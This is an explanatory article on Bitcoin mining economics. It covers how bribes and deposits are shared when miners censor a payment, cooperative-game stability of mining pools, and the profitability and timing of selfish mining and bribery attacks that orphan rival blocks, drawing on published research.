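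variance = λ_i × (1 − λ_i) × [n × b² + (V − n × b)²]

If the deposit is 100 tokens and the window is four blocks, a miner with 10% of the computing power can expect 10 tokens whatever the size of the bribe, because the bribes it pays and receives cancel out on average.

| Bribe per block | Standard deviation | Chance of getting nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% |
| 1 | 28.8 | 59% |
| 5 | 24.2 | 59% |
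| 20 | 13.4 | 59% |
| 25 | 15 | 66% |

With a bribe of 1 token, the miner has a 31% chance of receiving between 1 and 4 tokens and a 10% chance of receiving at least 96. The miner receives something more often, but nearly all the money still depends on the deciding block. In the earlier example, with a deposit of 400 and bribes of 2, the standard deviation falls only from 120 to 117.6.

The variance is lowest when

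b = V ÷ (n + 1)

which is 20 tokens here. All five blocks are then worth the same, for much the same reason that a pool should pay the same for every share. Awathare's alternative of dividing the whole deposit according to the blocks each miner censored corresponds to a bribe of 25. It is slightly less steady because the deciding block earns nothing.

Even with the best bribe, this miner has a 59% chance of getting nothing. Pools pay more steadily because they can measure work through thousands of shares, whereas the bribery contract counts only blocks, and there are just five.

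Small bribes make a miner's income steadier over longer windows because there are more of them. If miners could censor Alice for 144 blocks, bribes of 2 tokens would reduce the standard deviation on a 400-token deposit from 120 to about 34. But censorship is unlikely to last that long.

### One windfall is not an income

Miners who find blocks receive the bribes and the deposit along with the block rewards. If the bribe is V ÷ (n + 1), the attack has the same effect as a slightly larger reward for each of the five blocks. The miner's total income and its standard deviation rise by the same percentage. With any other bribe, the standard deviation rises by more. Sharing the deposit can therefore limit the extra uncertainty from the attack, but it cannot make total mining income steadier relative to its size.

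A small deposit adds very little uncertainty to a miner's income. Over five blocks, a miner with 10% of Bitcoin's computing power expects to earn about $94,000 from ordinary mining, with a standard deviation of $126,000. A chance at a $400 deposit has a standard deviation of $120.

Sharing also can't protect miners from a failed attack. If Bob reveals his secret only 10% of the time, a miner's expected income from a 100-token deposit falls to 1 token. Even if a perfect sharing scheme gave the miner exactly 10 tokens after every success, its income would still have a standard deviation of 3 tokens. All the members lose out when Bob keeps his secret, so none can compensate the others.

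A miner would need many successful attacks to earn a steady income from them. With the best bribe, the 10% miner needs about 180 independent successes a year to bring the standard deviation of this income down to 10% of its expected value, compared with 900 without sharing. Payers would probably notice the attacks long before there were that many, and would stop using the contract or fix the software that reveals their secrets too early.

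Finally, the miners most likely to win the deposit have the least reason to want steadier income. Suppose a miner with 10% of the computing power and $100 million in wealth attacks a $100,000 deposit. Its expected gain is $10,000, but by the same rule as for pool fees, the best possible sharing scheme is worth only about $7 to it. A small, poor miner would value the smoothing more relative to its expected gain, but is probably in a pool already. If that pool uses pay-per-share, the miner gets the same amount for each share whether or not the operator seizes a deposit.

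## Can a group of miners divide its income so that nobody leaves?

Awathare assumes that colluding miners share their gains in proportion to computing power, and checks only whether a single miner would rather defect. But a division that suits each miner individually may still give two of them a reason to leave together. Cooperative game theory studies when a group can prevent this.

Most research on this question in mining is about honest pools, not bribery. It finds that pools can never be completely stable if messages take time to travel, though on Bitcoin miners gain very little by switching pools. Members of a coalition that censors a payment to seize a deposit have much less to gain by leaving early on.

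### The core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus

Suppose miners X, Y and Z together earn 120 tokens a day. The value of a coalition is the amount its members can earn by working together without the others.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| X alone | 40 |
| Y alone | 30 |
| Z alone | 20 |
| X and Y | 96 |
| X and Z | 78 |
| Y and Z | 60 |
| All three | 120 |

A division of the 120 tokens is in the core if every subgroup gets at least what it could earn on its own. X and Y can earn 96 without Z, so Z can get at most 24. For the same reason, Y can get at most 42 and X at most 60. Paying X 58, Y 40 and Z 22 meets all these conditions. Paying the miners in proportion to what each earns alone would give X and Y only about 93 between them, so they would do better by leaving.

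The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. Z adds 20 tokens if it comes first, 38 if it joins X, 30 if it joins Y and 24 if it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average contribution is 26. X gets 54 and Y gets 40. This division is fair in the sense that it rewards contributions, but it isn't stable, because X and Y together get 94 and could earn 96 without Z.

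A coalition's complaint is what it could earn by itself minus what it gets. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Here it is the division of 58, 40 and 22 tokens, which gives every pair 2 more than it could earn by leaving. If the core contains any divisions, the nucleolus is one of them.

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose three equal miners earn 90 tokens together and any two of them can earn 66. If all three split the money equally, X and Y can leave and get 33 each. Z, left with 24, can offer X 35 to switch partners and keep 31 for itself, and then Y has a reason to make an offer of its own. No division prevents this, because the three pairs would need shares totaling at least 198 tokens to stay. Each miner belongs to two pairs, so any division of the 90 tokens counts each share twice and gives the pairs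 a total of only 180. In general, if any two of three equal miners can earn more than two thirds of the total, no division satisfies every pair.

If blocks travelled instantly, honest miners would have exactly one stable way to divide their income. A coalition with 40% of the computing power would earn 40% of the rewards whatever the others did, so each miner would insist on at least its own share of the computing power, and those shares add up to the whole. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) shows that, if miners care only about average income, this proportional rule is the only one that pays out the full reward, treats equal miners equally, and gives miners no reason to split into several identities or, in a weak sense, to collude. But because the core (the set of stable divisions) contains only the proportional division, even a small bonus for size can leave it empty.

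### Why delay favours large pools

*Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues, 2015) shows that network delay creates such a bonus by causing forks. In a fork, each pool builds on its own block, so the larger pool is more likely to find the next block and win the fork.

Members of a pool also rarely compete with one another. The manager sends them only a short block header to work on, and they send back only a solution, while separate pools exchange whole blocks. In the model, a message takes time d inside a pool and time D between pools. If a member finds a block at time t, the manager learns of it at t + d, the other members at t + 2d, and the other pools at t + d + D.

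For two solo miners, the paper gives an exact formula for each one's share of the blocks that stay in the chain. If ε is the delay divided by the average time between blocks, and ε is small, the larger miner's bonus is roughly

2 × ε × λ_1 × λ_2 × (λ_1 − λ_2)

The term 2 × ε × λ_1 × λ_2 is the chance of a fork, and λ_1 − λ_2 is the larger miner's advantage in winning it. Equal miners get no bonus. The exact formula gives these results for a miner with 55% of the computing power against one with 45%:

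| Delay, as a multiple of the time between blocks | Larger miner's share of the rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 55.5% |
| 1 | 59.2% |
| 5 | 74.4% |
| 20 | 98.3% |

With very long delays, each miner is in effect building its own chain, and the faster one almost always wins.

### A pool's income depends on how its rivals are organised

A mining pool's value depends on how its rivals are grouped, whereas each coalition in the example of X, Y and Z had a fixed value. Suppose a pool has 20% of the computing power and the delay is a tenth of the time between blocks. If its rivals are eight pools with 10% each, the pool gets about 20.3% of the rewards, because it wins most of its forks. If those rivals combine into one pool with 80%, it gets only 18.2%.

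Lewenberg and colleagues define a pool's value as its share of the rewards, given how the other miners are grouped. To test whether a set of miners would gain by leaving, they assume that all the other miners stay in their current pools. A division of income is stable if no set of miners can gain by leaving under that assumption.

They prove that no division is stable, however miners are grouped, if three conditions hold:

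- The pools' combined income is fixed.
- Unless all pools are the same size, the largest gets more than its proportional share.
- No single miner has half or more of the computing power.

The proof starts from the fact that in any division, at least one miner gets its proportional share or more. The other miners together then get no more than their proportional share, but they have over half of the computing power. If they formed one pool, it would be the largest and would earn more than its proportional share, so they could all gain by leaving.

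For example, miners with 40%, 35% and 25% of the computing power might share a pool that pays in proportion to it. The two smaller miners get 60% of the rewards, but could get more in a pool of their own. If the large miner gives up some of its income to keep them, at least one of them gets more than its proportional share. The large miner can then leave with the other.

All three conditions matter. If all the miners earned twice as much in one pool as they could in separate pools, a proportional division would be stable. If income depended only on the number of members, equal payments would be stable. And if one miner had 60% of the computing power and its pool always won everything, giving that miner all the income would be stable, since the others could earn nothing without that miner.

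### Mergers and splits

The proof may require almost the whole network to regroup at once, which would be hard to organise. Lewenberg and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker test, which only allows some members of a pool to split off or one pool to merge with all or part of another.

Some games pass this test but fail the stricter one. In the paper's eight-player example, no merger or split would make the players involved better off, but a wider regrouping would.

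Mining generally fails even the weaker test, because whenever there are at least three pools, the two smallest can raise their combined income by merging. With one or two pools, the regrouping in the earlier proof is itself a split or a merger, so some miners can still gain by moving.

Merging helps small pools in three ways. Their blocks no longer compete with each other, and together they win more forks against everyone else. Merging also orphans fewer blocks, so the network needs to find fewer blocks to keep the chain growing at its target rate. The difficulty therefore rises and forks become rarer for everyone, which mostly benefits small pools.

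All this holds only if communication inside a pool is fast enough. If the manager takes too long to tell members about a new block, they waste so much work that they are better off mining alone. The proof shows that a short enough delay exists for any given set of miners, but doesn't give a number.

With only two miners, there is one stable division. Their combined income is fixed, so each must get exactly what it would earn alone.

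### Simulations with 3, 10 and 20 miners

To find how fast a pool has to be, Lewenberg and colleagues use a simpler model. It has N equal miners, and only one pool can form, while everyone outside it mines alone. They estimate the pool's income by treating the pool as one miner and all the outsiders as another. With more than three miners, the core is empty if

d ≤ D × (N − 3) ÷ [2 × (N + 1) × (1 + D × target block rate)]

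When blocks are slow, the last term is close to 1. A pool among 10 miners then needs an internal delay of at most about 32% of the delay between pools. The limit is about 40% for 20 miners and approaches 50% for very large networks. For three miners, the paper uses the two-thirds rule directly and finds the internal delay at which a pair still earns more than two thirds of the rewards.

The researchers ran two sets of simulations to check their approximations. In one, three, ten or twenty equal miners worked alone, and the chain grew at close to the predicted rate. If the delay equals the average time between blocks, then by the formula about 67% of blocks survive with three miners, 55% with ten and 52.5% with twenty.

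In the other, they put 2 of 3 miners, 5 of 10 or 10 of 20 into one pool and set its internal delay to the longest the theory allowed. The pool's simulated share of the rewards was at least as large as the estimate, so the core is still empty when the simulated figures replace the estimates.

These simulations support the estimates of what pools would earn, but not the prediction that miners will keep moving. The model assumes that every message between pools takes the same time, and it leaves out pool fees, the effort of switching and miners' preference for steady income.

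### Too small to matter on Bitcoin

On Bitcoin, the bonus for size is tiny because blocks arrive so far apart. Suppose one pool has 30% of the computing power, seven others have 10% each, and one block in 1,000 is orphaned, which is Anthony Towns's estimate. If every pool acts like a single miner and delays are the same everywhere, the large pool loses about one in 1,500 of its blocks and each small pool loses about one in 875.

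A miner that moves from a small pool to the large one raises its income by about 0.05%. A 0.1-percentage-point difference in pool fees would outweigh that gain. *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining* (2025) reports that earlier estimates of how forks affect fairness were off by more than 100%, but doubling the gain would bring it to only 0.1%. With one-minute blocks and the same delays, the gain would be about ten times as large.

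Lewenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small when blocks are created slowly. They expected it to grow as Bitcoin changed to handle more payments. At the time, Bitcoin could process up to 3.3 transactions a second, compared with 47,000 for Visa. But Bitcoin still aims for a block every ten minutes, so a miner today has little reason to change pools for this bonus.

Larger pools might one day gain even without delays. In *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, Kim and Seo (2024) consider a future in which fees make up much of a miner's income. Just after a block, few well-paying transactions remain in the mempool. A miner may then save money by switching off its machines until more arrive, and in equilibrium larger miners wait longer.

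Two miners who merge can still run their machines as they did before, so they earn at least as much together as they did apart. Their rivals can also benefit. When a large miner waits longer, blocks arrive more slowly and the difficulty falls. In a simulation with one large and one small miner, the small miner's profit per unit of computing power rose as the large one became more dominant. The large miner's profit per unit started to rise only once the small miner had stopped waiting.

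Total profit in this model depends on how miners group together, because waiting saves electricity. The proof that no division is stable therefore doesn't apply, and a large enough group might find a stable division. This isn't a pressing issue for Bitcoin, because Kim and Seo found no sign of deliberate pauses in data from 2022 and 2023, and miners have little reason to wait for fees when fees are worth only 0.6% of the subsidy.

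### When members care about risk

The models so far use only average income, although many miners join pools to make their income steadier. *A Nucleolus-Based Quota Allocation Model for the Bitcoin-Refunded Blockchain Network* (Bolonhez, 2020) values a coalition's income as a weighted average of its expected income and its average income in the worst 25% of cases (its conditional value at risk).

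Suppose mining has no costs, and a miner with 10% of the network's computing power can join a pool that would then have 60%. Over a single block, both the miner alone and the pool earn nothing in the worst quarter of cases, so joining doesn't help by this measure. Over six blocks, the miner alone still earns nothing in the worst quarter, but the pool finds an average of 2.1 blocks in its worst quarter, and the miner's sixth of that income is worth 0.35 block rewards. Bolonhez likewise finds that pooling isn't strictly beneficial over one block but is beneficial over longer periods.

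That benefit gives the pool something extra to share, but Bolonhez finds that neither paying members equally nor paying them in proportion to computing power is guaranteed to keep the group together, especially over longer periods. One possible reason is that members in this model share costs as well as rewards. If two miners each bring in 100 tokens but one spends 50 on electricity and the other 80, splitting the combined profit equally gives each of them 35, while the more efficient miner could make 50 alone.

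Bolonhez's title mentions the nucleolus, but the work defines it as the set of all divisions that no subgroup would reject, which is usually called the core. The method minimises the largest complaint without going on to the next largest, so it finds a stable division if there is one, but not necessarily the nucleolus in the usual sense.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* proves that, when miners are risk-averse, no worthwhile reward rule can treat equal miners equally, stay within its budget and prevent miners from gaining by splitting their identities or colluding. Pools are a form of collusion in this sense, since their members agree to share what the protocol pays to one winner. The problem would disappear if the protocol divided every block reward among all miners in proportion to computing power.

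### A few large miners and many tiny ones

Pools can also give their members power over the chain. Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras (2019), in *Oceanic Games*, measure this power with a version of the Shapley value. They use a model that John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley published in 1978, which has a few large players and an "ocean" of tiny ones. A large miner's power is the probability that, when players join a coalition in random order, its arrival raises the coalition's share of the computing power from below 50% to at least 50%.

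| Hash shares: large miner 1, large miner 2, ocean | Power: miner 1, miner 2, ocean |
|---|---|
| 40%, 9%, 51% | 65%, 4%, 31% |
| 25%, 24%, 51% | 26%, 24%, 50% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 44%, 11%, 44% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 25%, 25%, 50% |

A miner with 40% of the computing power has 65% of the power if its main rival is small, but only 25% if the rival is equally large. In the second case, the ocean of small miners has half the power with only 20% of the computing power, because either large miner needs only half of the ocean to reach a majority.

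Miners usually gain power by merging. If nobody else is large and miners with a fifth of the computing resources merge, they get a quarter of the power. Milnor and Shapley had proved that a new large player has the same power per unit of resources as the ocean of small miners had before it arrived. Some readers took this as evidence that miners have no reason to form a cartel. Leonardos and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because the same newcomers would usually have less power per unit if they joined the ocean separately than if they acted as one.

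They found an exception when one miner already had more than a third of the computing power. Newcomers then had more power if they stayed separate. But this hardly protects the network, because tiny miners could gain even more by joining the largest one. In data from March 2019, Bitcoin's larger pools also had more power per unit of computing power than its smaller ones.

These figures measure control, not income. A pool with 40% of the computing power still finds about 40% of the blocks, however much control the model assigns it. The results therefore matter most for attacks that need a majority, such as orphaning every block that contains a certain payment. The model leaves out the cost of such attacks and any reluctance among miners to take part.

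*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) returns to honest pools, but in proof of stake. In its model, a pool gets a fixed reward if its members' coins reach a threshold, and nothing otherwise. The paper compares paying members in proportion to their coins with paying them their Shapley values.

Proportional payments always allow an equilibrium with as many successful pools as possible. With Shapley payments, the maximum possible number of successful pools can be up to about a third higher than the number in the best equilibrium, if there are enough tiny players and every large player has more than a quarter of the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 3 coins and each large player has 2. A pool with one large player and 2 coins from tiny players is stable. The large player gets half of the reward, and each of the other coins earns a quarter.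 But the pool holds 4 coins when 3 would be enough, so fewer pools can form.

Shapley payments have an advantage when players can pretend to be several people. In the equilibria that Kiayias and colleagues construct, a large player can't gain by spreading its coins over several pools, as it sometimes can under proportional payments. Suppose the threshold is 10, two players with 6 coins each share one pool, and another pool has exactly 10 coins. Each player in the shared pool gets half of its reward. If one of them moves a single coin to the other pool, it gets 5/11 of one reward and 1/11 of the other, or about 55% of a reward in total.

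This comparison doesn't carry over directly to Bitcoin, where a pool of any size can win blocks. A coalition that wants to censor a payment does face something like a threshold, because it needs nearly all of the computing power, but it can win only one deposit.

### Dividing a seized deposit

Awathare doesn't calculate a core for the attack on He-HTLC, but the rules of the attack imply one. Suppose that any miner outside the coalition would include Alice's claim. A coalition can then seize the deposit (V) only if it finds every block in the censorship window (n) and the deciding block after it. If its members have a combined hash share of λ_C, its value, ignoring fees, is

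V × λ_C^(n + 1)

If all miners join, they are certain to win the whole deposit, provided that Bob reveals his secret. A proportional division promises any subgroup V × λ_C. Since λ_C is at most 1, raising it to a higher power can't make it larger, so no subgroup could expect more by leaving. Proportional payments are therefore in the core. With a deposit of 400 tokens and a window of four blocks, the difference is large:

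| Subgroup's hash share | What it can expect if it leaves | Its proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6 | 133.3 |
| Two thirds | 52.7 | 266.7 |
| 90% | 236.2 | 360 |
| 99% | 380.4 | 396 |

If a censoring coalition has three equal miners, a pair that leaves can expect only 13% of the deposit, far below the two-thirds threshold beyond which no division would keep every pair from leaving. Honest pools are unstable because a group can leave and earn slightly more than its share. A group that leaves the censoring coalition loses most of the deposit it could have earned, because the remaining miners can end the attack.

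The core also contains many other divisions, so miners could bargain hard over their shares. A miner with 1% of the computing power would get 4 tokens in a proportional division. But the other miners can expect only 380.4 tokens without it, so it could demand up to 19.6 before they had a reason to exclude it. If the window were 144 blocks, it could demand about 307.

The Shapley value reflects this bargaining strength. If two miners have 90% and 10% of the computing power, it gives the smaller miner 82 tokens instead of 40. The nucleolus gives the same amounts because both methods split the gain from cooperation equally when a group has two members.

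The result changes if outsiders also leave out Alice's claim in the hope of seizing the deposit themselves. A subgroup that leaves can then still expect V × λ_C, its proportional share. The proportional division is now the only one in the core, and nobody loses by leaving. If locking up money in the bribery contract costs anything, the members have less than 400 tokens to share, while the amounts they could expect outside it still total 400, so the core is empty. A formal agreement is therefore most stable when miners believe that the censorship would fail without it.

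Even then, an agreement that nobody would reject in advance can fail later. A miner with 0.1% of the computing power has a proportional share of 0.4 tokens. Before anyone has found a block, the miner's chance of collecting Alice's fee from the next one is worth only 0.001 tokens, so it should join. But if it then finds a block, it should take the 1-token fee, and the whole coalition loses the deposit.

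The core doesn't capture this because it is based on what groups can expect to earn before mining starts. To hold the coalition together, the payments also have to satisfy the miner who finds each block. Paying bribes per censored block can do this. The bribes cancel out on average, so the division stays in the core.

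## When does it pay to bribe miners to replace a rival's block?

A pool can profit by bribing others to orphan a rival's block if the bribe is less than the pool's share of the hash rate times the block reward. Unlike censoring a payment to seize a deposit, orphaning a block earns miners no extra coins at first. The profit comes when the network lowers the mining difficulty to make up for the lost blocks, so the pool has to pay bribes for more than two weeks before it gets anything back. The plan also works only if other pools take the money and don't retaliate.

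### Selfish mining

A miner can also waste its rivals' work without bribing anyone. In selfish mining, it keeps a new block secret and mines on top of it, while everyone else works on a branch that it may be able to orphan. The aim, according to the forum post *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, is to make rivals lose more blocks than the selfish miner does. Finkbeiner, Najd and colleagues, in *SoK*, describe how the miner responds when somebody else publishes a block:

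- If it is one block ahead, it publishes its secret block. The two branches are now equally long, and the next block decides which one survives.
- If it is two blocks ahead, it publishes both. Its branch is now longer, so the others switch to it and the rival loses its block.
- If it is further ahead, it publishes only its oldest secret block and keeps mining on the rest.

Ties are risky, because the selfish miner can lose a block that it could have published safely. Eyal and Sirer, who introduced the strategy in 2013, showed that it raises the miner's share of the rewards if

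λ_i > (1 − γ) ÷ (3 − 2 × γ)

where γ is the fraction of the other miners' computing power that works on the selfish miner's block during a tie. The miner needs more than 33% of the network's computing power if nobody else supports its block, and more than 25% if half of the others do. Ghasemi, Ameri and Meybodi (2026), in *The Joint Channel Threshold*, report that models with better-equipped attackers have since brought the threshold down to single digits. A group called Qubic tried the strategy on Monero, as *Inside Qubic’s Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) documents.

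### Why the profit comes later

Until the difficulty changes, a miner finds the same number of blocks per day whatever happens to its rivals' blocks. Orphaned blocks only delay the next adjustment. If rivals lose 200 blocks, miners have to find 2,216 blocks to add 2,016 to the chain, which takes 15.4 days instead of 14. The difficulty then falls by 9%, and everyone finds blocks faster with the same machines.

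If rivals keep losing 200 blocks every two weeks, a pool with 30% of the computing power finds 665 blocks in that time instead of 605. The 60 extra blocks are 30% of the 200 lost.

A selfish miner loses some of its own blocks too, so it usually starts by earning less than it would honestly. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, in *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018), calculated how long a miner who starts just after an adjustment needs to catch up:

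break-even time = two weeks × q′ × (δ − 1) ÷ (q′ − q)

Here q is the miner's share of the computing power, q′ is its share of the blocks that stay in the chain, and δ is the time the first 2,016 blocks take, divided by the normal two weeks. The next table applies the formula to a selfish miner with 35% of the computing power.

| Other miners who support it in a tie | Income before the first adjustment, compared with honest mining | Share of rewards | Break-even time |
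|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% lower | 36.7% | 15 weeks |
| Half | 11% lower | 41.6% | 4 weeks |
| All | The same | 46.6% | Just under 3 weeks |

In every row, a quarter of all blocks are orphaned and the first difficulty adjustment comes after about 19 days. In an example from *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020), the miner comes out ahead only at the fifth adjustment, after about ten weeks.

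*Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) suggests that the wait before selfish mining becomes profitable may be one reason nobody has detected a long selfish mining campaign on Bitcoin. It also shows that selfish mining can pay immediately if fees vary enough from block to block, because the miner can then risk a block with low fees to orphan one with high fees. Bitcoin miners have little to gain this way at today's low fees.

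### Paying for help in a tie

A selfish miner may be willing to pay other miners to support its block in a tie, because their support is so valuable. *Power Adjusting and Bribery Racing* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls this bribery selfish mining. A miner who found neither of the two competing blocks normally earns the same on either branch, so a small bribe is enough to decide which one they extend. The attacker can include in its secret block a payment that anyone can claim. Those coins exist only on the attacker's branch, so miners have to extend that branch to collect them. Gao and colleagues found that bribery could earn the attacker 10% more than ordinary selfish mining.

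The pool that found the competing block will usually refuse the bribe because it earns more by staying on its own branch, as in b10c's example. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel, 2025) includes this in its calculations. A petty-compliant pool follows the rules unless another branch pays more.

In their model, a selfish pool does best when its rivals are small, because then only a small part of the network has a reason to resist in each tie. A pool with 30% of the computing power gets 35.3% of the rewards if its rivals have 40%, 20% and 10%, but 41.1% if it has eight rivals with 8.75% each. Newman reached a similar conclusion about bribing a majority.

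Sarenche and colleagues prove that if other pools will switch branches for any gain, however small, the largest pool always profits from selfish mining, even with much less than 25% of the computing power. According to Finkbeiner and Najd's survey, if only a quarter of the miners choose the branch that pays more, the share of computing power needed for classic selfish mining falls from 33% to 26.5%. The survey also describes a version in which the attacker recruits helpers before publishing anything. The attacker proves to them that it has a secret branch, without revealing the blocks, and backs its promise to pay with collateral in a contract. If half of the miners are open to such offers, the attack can be profitable for a miner with 20% of the computing power.

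Paid support also makes selfish mining profitable sooner. Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh (2026) report in *When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?* that classic selfish mining typically takes tens of weeks to break even. With realistic fees, paying rational miners to help can make it profitable up to 15 times sooner at the same hash share. In the example with fixed rewards, full support cuts the time to break even from 15 weeks to just under three, a factor of about five and a half, before the cost of the bribes. Changing fees probably account for part of the larger speedup.

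The fastest strategy is often not the most profitable in the long run. Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh found that alternating between strategies, as some researchers had suggested, rarely beats sticking to the best single strategy, either in speed or in long-term profit. For example, a miner might mine selfishly until the difficulty falls and then honestly while it is low.

The researchers also gave a general-purpose language model and a fixed decision tree the same criteria for choosing a strategy, along with the network's condition in each difficulty period. Both reliably picked the most profitable strategy, at low cost. This shows that an attacker no longer needs much expertise to choose among the known attacks, since a simple set of rules is enough, but the attacker still needs a large share of the computing power. It doesn't show that a language model can invent a better attack, because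 the researchers supplied the selection criteria.

### Paying others to orphan a block

A selfish miner has to find a block before it can attack, and the attack puts that block at risk. Sarenche and colleagues propose a bribery attack that avoids both problems, in which a pool pays others to mine a block that competes with a third pool's block.

Here α, instead of λ, denotes a hash share. The briber has a share α_A and the target has α_i. ε measures how reluctant the other pools are to break the rules. A pool deviates only if it expects to gain more than ε block rewards for each block it finds. If ε is 0.02, this threshold is about $3,800 per block at the November 2026 price.

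The attack has four steps:

1. The target publishes a block. The briber sets up a contract on another blockchain, which offers α_i + ε block rewards to whoever mines a competing block at the same height, and a further ε to whoever extends that competitor.
2. The other pools go back to the previous block and try to find a competitor. The briber itself mines on the target's block for now.
3. Whoever finds a competitor proves it to the contract and collects the first bribe. Every pool except the target then switches to the new block, where the second bribe is on offer.
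4. The next block decides the race. One of the two competing blocks loses its place in the chain, and the briber profits whichever it is.

If somebody extends the target's block before a competitor appears, the attempt fails and the briber gets its deposit back.

The bribe has to be larger when the target is larger. A pool that finds a competing block keeps the first bribe whatever happens, but it loses the block reward if the target finds the next block, which happens with probability α_i. The first bribe must therefore be α_i block rewards to cover this risk, plus ε to overcome the pool's reluctance. The second bribe adds another ε, for a total of α_i + 2ε.

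The most that the briber can afford is α_A block rewards. Miners have to replace each orphaned block before the difficulty can adjust again, and the briber finds a fraction α_A of the replacements. The attack is therefore profitable if

α_A > α_i + 2ε

Suppose the briber has 30% of the computing power, the target has 10% and ε is 0.02. The bribes total 0.14 block rewards (about $26,000). Once the difficulty has adjusted, each orphaned block earns the briber 0.30 rewards ($56,000), for a net profit of 0.16 rewards ($30,000). The briber could profitably attack any pool with less than 26% of the computing power.

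The briber loses money in the first period. If it orphans 200 blocks before the first difficulty adjustment, which takes 15.4 days, it spends 28 block rewards, about $5.3 million, while its mining income per day stays the same. If the attack continues at the same rate, the briber then gains 32 rewards every two weeks, so it breaks even about four weeks after the attack began. Sarenche and colleagues likewise found that real pools would lose money for more than two weeks before their position began to improve.

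A briber that doesn't want to use another blockchain can offer the bribes as transaction fees that miners can collect only on the competing branch. This costs more, about 0.153 rewards in the example, because a miner whose block loses the race gets no bribe. It also requires the other pools to trust the briber to act against its own interest. Once a competitor exists, the briber would rather see the target win, since it then pays nothing and still benefits from the orphaned block. Under the contract, the briber owes the first bribe whichever block wins, so it has no such reason to switch sides.

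### Which pools could profit?

Sarenche and colleagues compared bribery with selfish mining using the pools' shares of Bitcoin's computing power in the first eight months of 2024, assuming that ε was zero. The selfish mining results below are theirs, and the bribery results come from applying their formula to the same shares.

| Pool | Hash share | Share of rewards from selfish mining | Share of rewards from bribery, after bribes |
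|---|---|---|---|
| F2Pool | 11.5% | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| ViaBTC | 12.9% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| AntPool | 24.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% |

For the two smaller pools, bribery pays much better than withholding blocks. These pools seldom have a secret block and often lose the races they start, whereas a briber can attack whenever a smaller pool finds a block. ViaBTC would gain more than $400,000 a day at the November 2026 price. For AntPool, the two strategies are about equally profitable.

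These results depend heavily on ε. If ε is 0.02, ViaBTC can no longer afford to attack F2Pool, and its share of the rewards falls to about 13.7%. Above 0.064, it can't profit from attacking anyone. The attack is therefore useless to ViaBTC if other pools require an expected gain of at least about $12,000 to orphan a rival's block. Nobody has measured how much a real pool would require, and a pool that depends on its reputation to keep its members might require more than that.

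Everyone would also notice these attacks, because by the same formula the three in the table would orphan between 16% and 22% of all blocks, far above the normal rate. The briber needs to know who found each block to set the bribe, and it has to advertise the offer to other pools. More than 92% of blocks in the 2024 data carried a pool's name, so the briber could easily choose targets, but others could also easily see which pools were losing blocks and which were not.

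Sarenche and colleagues describe a less visible way to waste rivals' work, called a distraction attack. A pool that has found a secret block promises to reveal it once somebody solves an easier puzzle, and pays for the solution. Work on that puzzle doesn't count towards Bitcoin blocks, so the difficulty later falls even though no blocks are orphaned. Suppose a pool with 40% of the computing power pays 0.04 block rewards per solution and ε is 0.02. Other miners prefer the easier puzzle if it is at least five times easier than Bitcoin's, and the attacker profits as long as it is less than ten times easier. The attacker must have a block to reveal, because otherwise it would have to pay more for the wasted work than it gains.

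### Everyone gains, but only one pool pays

An orphaned block lowers the difficulty for all miners, including those uninvolved in the attack. The next table shows the average outcome when a 30% pool orphans a block in a race with a 10% target and ε is 0.02. The amounts are in block rewards, after the difficulty adjusts and with the briber paying both bribes.

| | Lower difficulty | Blocks lost in the race | Bribes | Total |
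|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briber (30%) | +0.30 | 0 | −0.14 | +0.16 |
| Target (10%) | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.80 |
| All other miners (60%) | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.64 |

Relative to their size, the other miners gain twice as much as the briber. If a second large pool with 25% of the hash power lets the first one pay, it gets 0.25 rewards per orphaned block, so it has little reason to share the cost or make the first offer. Awathare's attack has the same free-rider problem, although here a single large pool can afford to pay for everyone.

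Sarenche and colleagues allow only one pool to attack. In each attack, the other pools can either follow the usual rules or take the bribe if it pays enough, but they can't offer bribes themselves. The researchers acknowledge that in reality, another pool could defend a block by offering a higher bribe.

The target stands to lose 0.80 rewards, while the briber can't profitably offer more than 0.30. If the briber offered that much and ε were zero, the target could make its own block equally attractive by offering 0.20 rewards to whoever extended it, and the briber would make no profit. But the target would give up a fifth of its reward each time, while the briber would get its deposit back whenever nobody mined a competing block. A pool might therefore use the offer to hurt a smaller rival at little cost to itself, even when it doesn't expect to orphan many blocks.

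The other pools in the model also ignore how an orphaned block affects the difficulty. If they considered this, they would accept smaller bribes. A pool larger than the target could even gain without a bribe by replacing the target's block with its own, as long as other miners supported it. But a pool that thinks this far ahead may also realise that its own blocks will be replaced next.

### The venal miner's dilemma

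Gao and colleagues found that when miners all take bribes from a selfish miner, they can earn less than if they had all refused, even though each one gains by supporting the attacker's branch. The researchers call this the venal miner's dilemma. A miner weighs the bribe against its prospects in a single race, in which somebody else's block is at risk. Over many races, the bribes also help the attacker orphan the recipients' own blocks.

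*Novel bribery mining attacks in the bitcoin system* (2023) gives figures for a related attack, in which the briber keeps its blocks secret for longer than a selfish miner would. The attacker has 36% of the computing power and tries to bribe two pools that have 29% and 27%. The table shows how much each pool's income changes compared with honest mining, with the 29% pool first.

| | 27% pool accepts | 27% pool refuses |
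|---|---|---|
| 29% pool accepts | −3.0%, −2.5% | +7.9%, −8.5% |
| 29% pool refuses | −9.2%, +10.3% | +1.5%, +4.1% |

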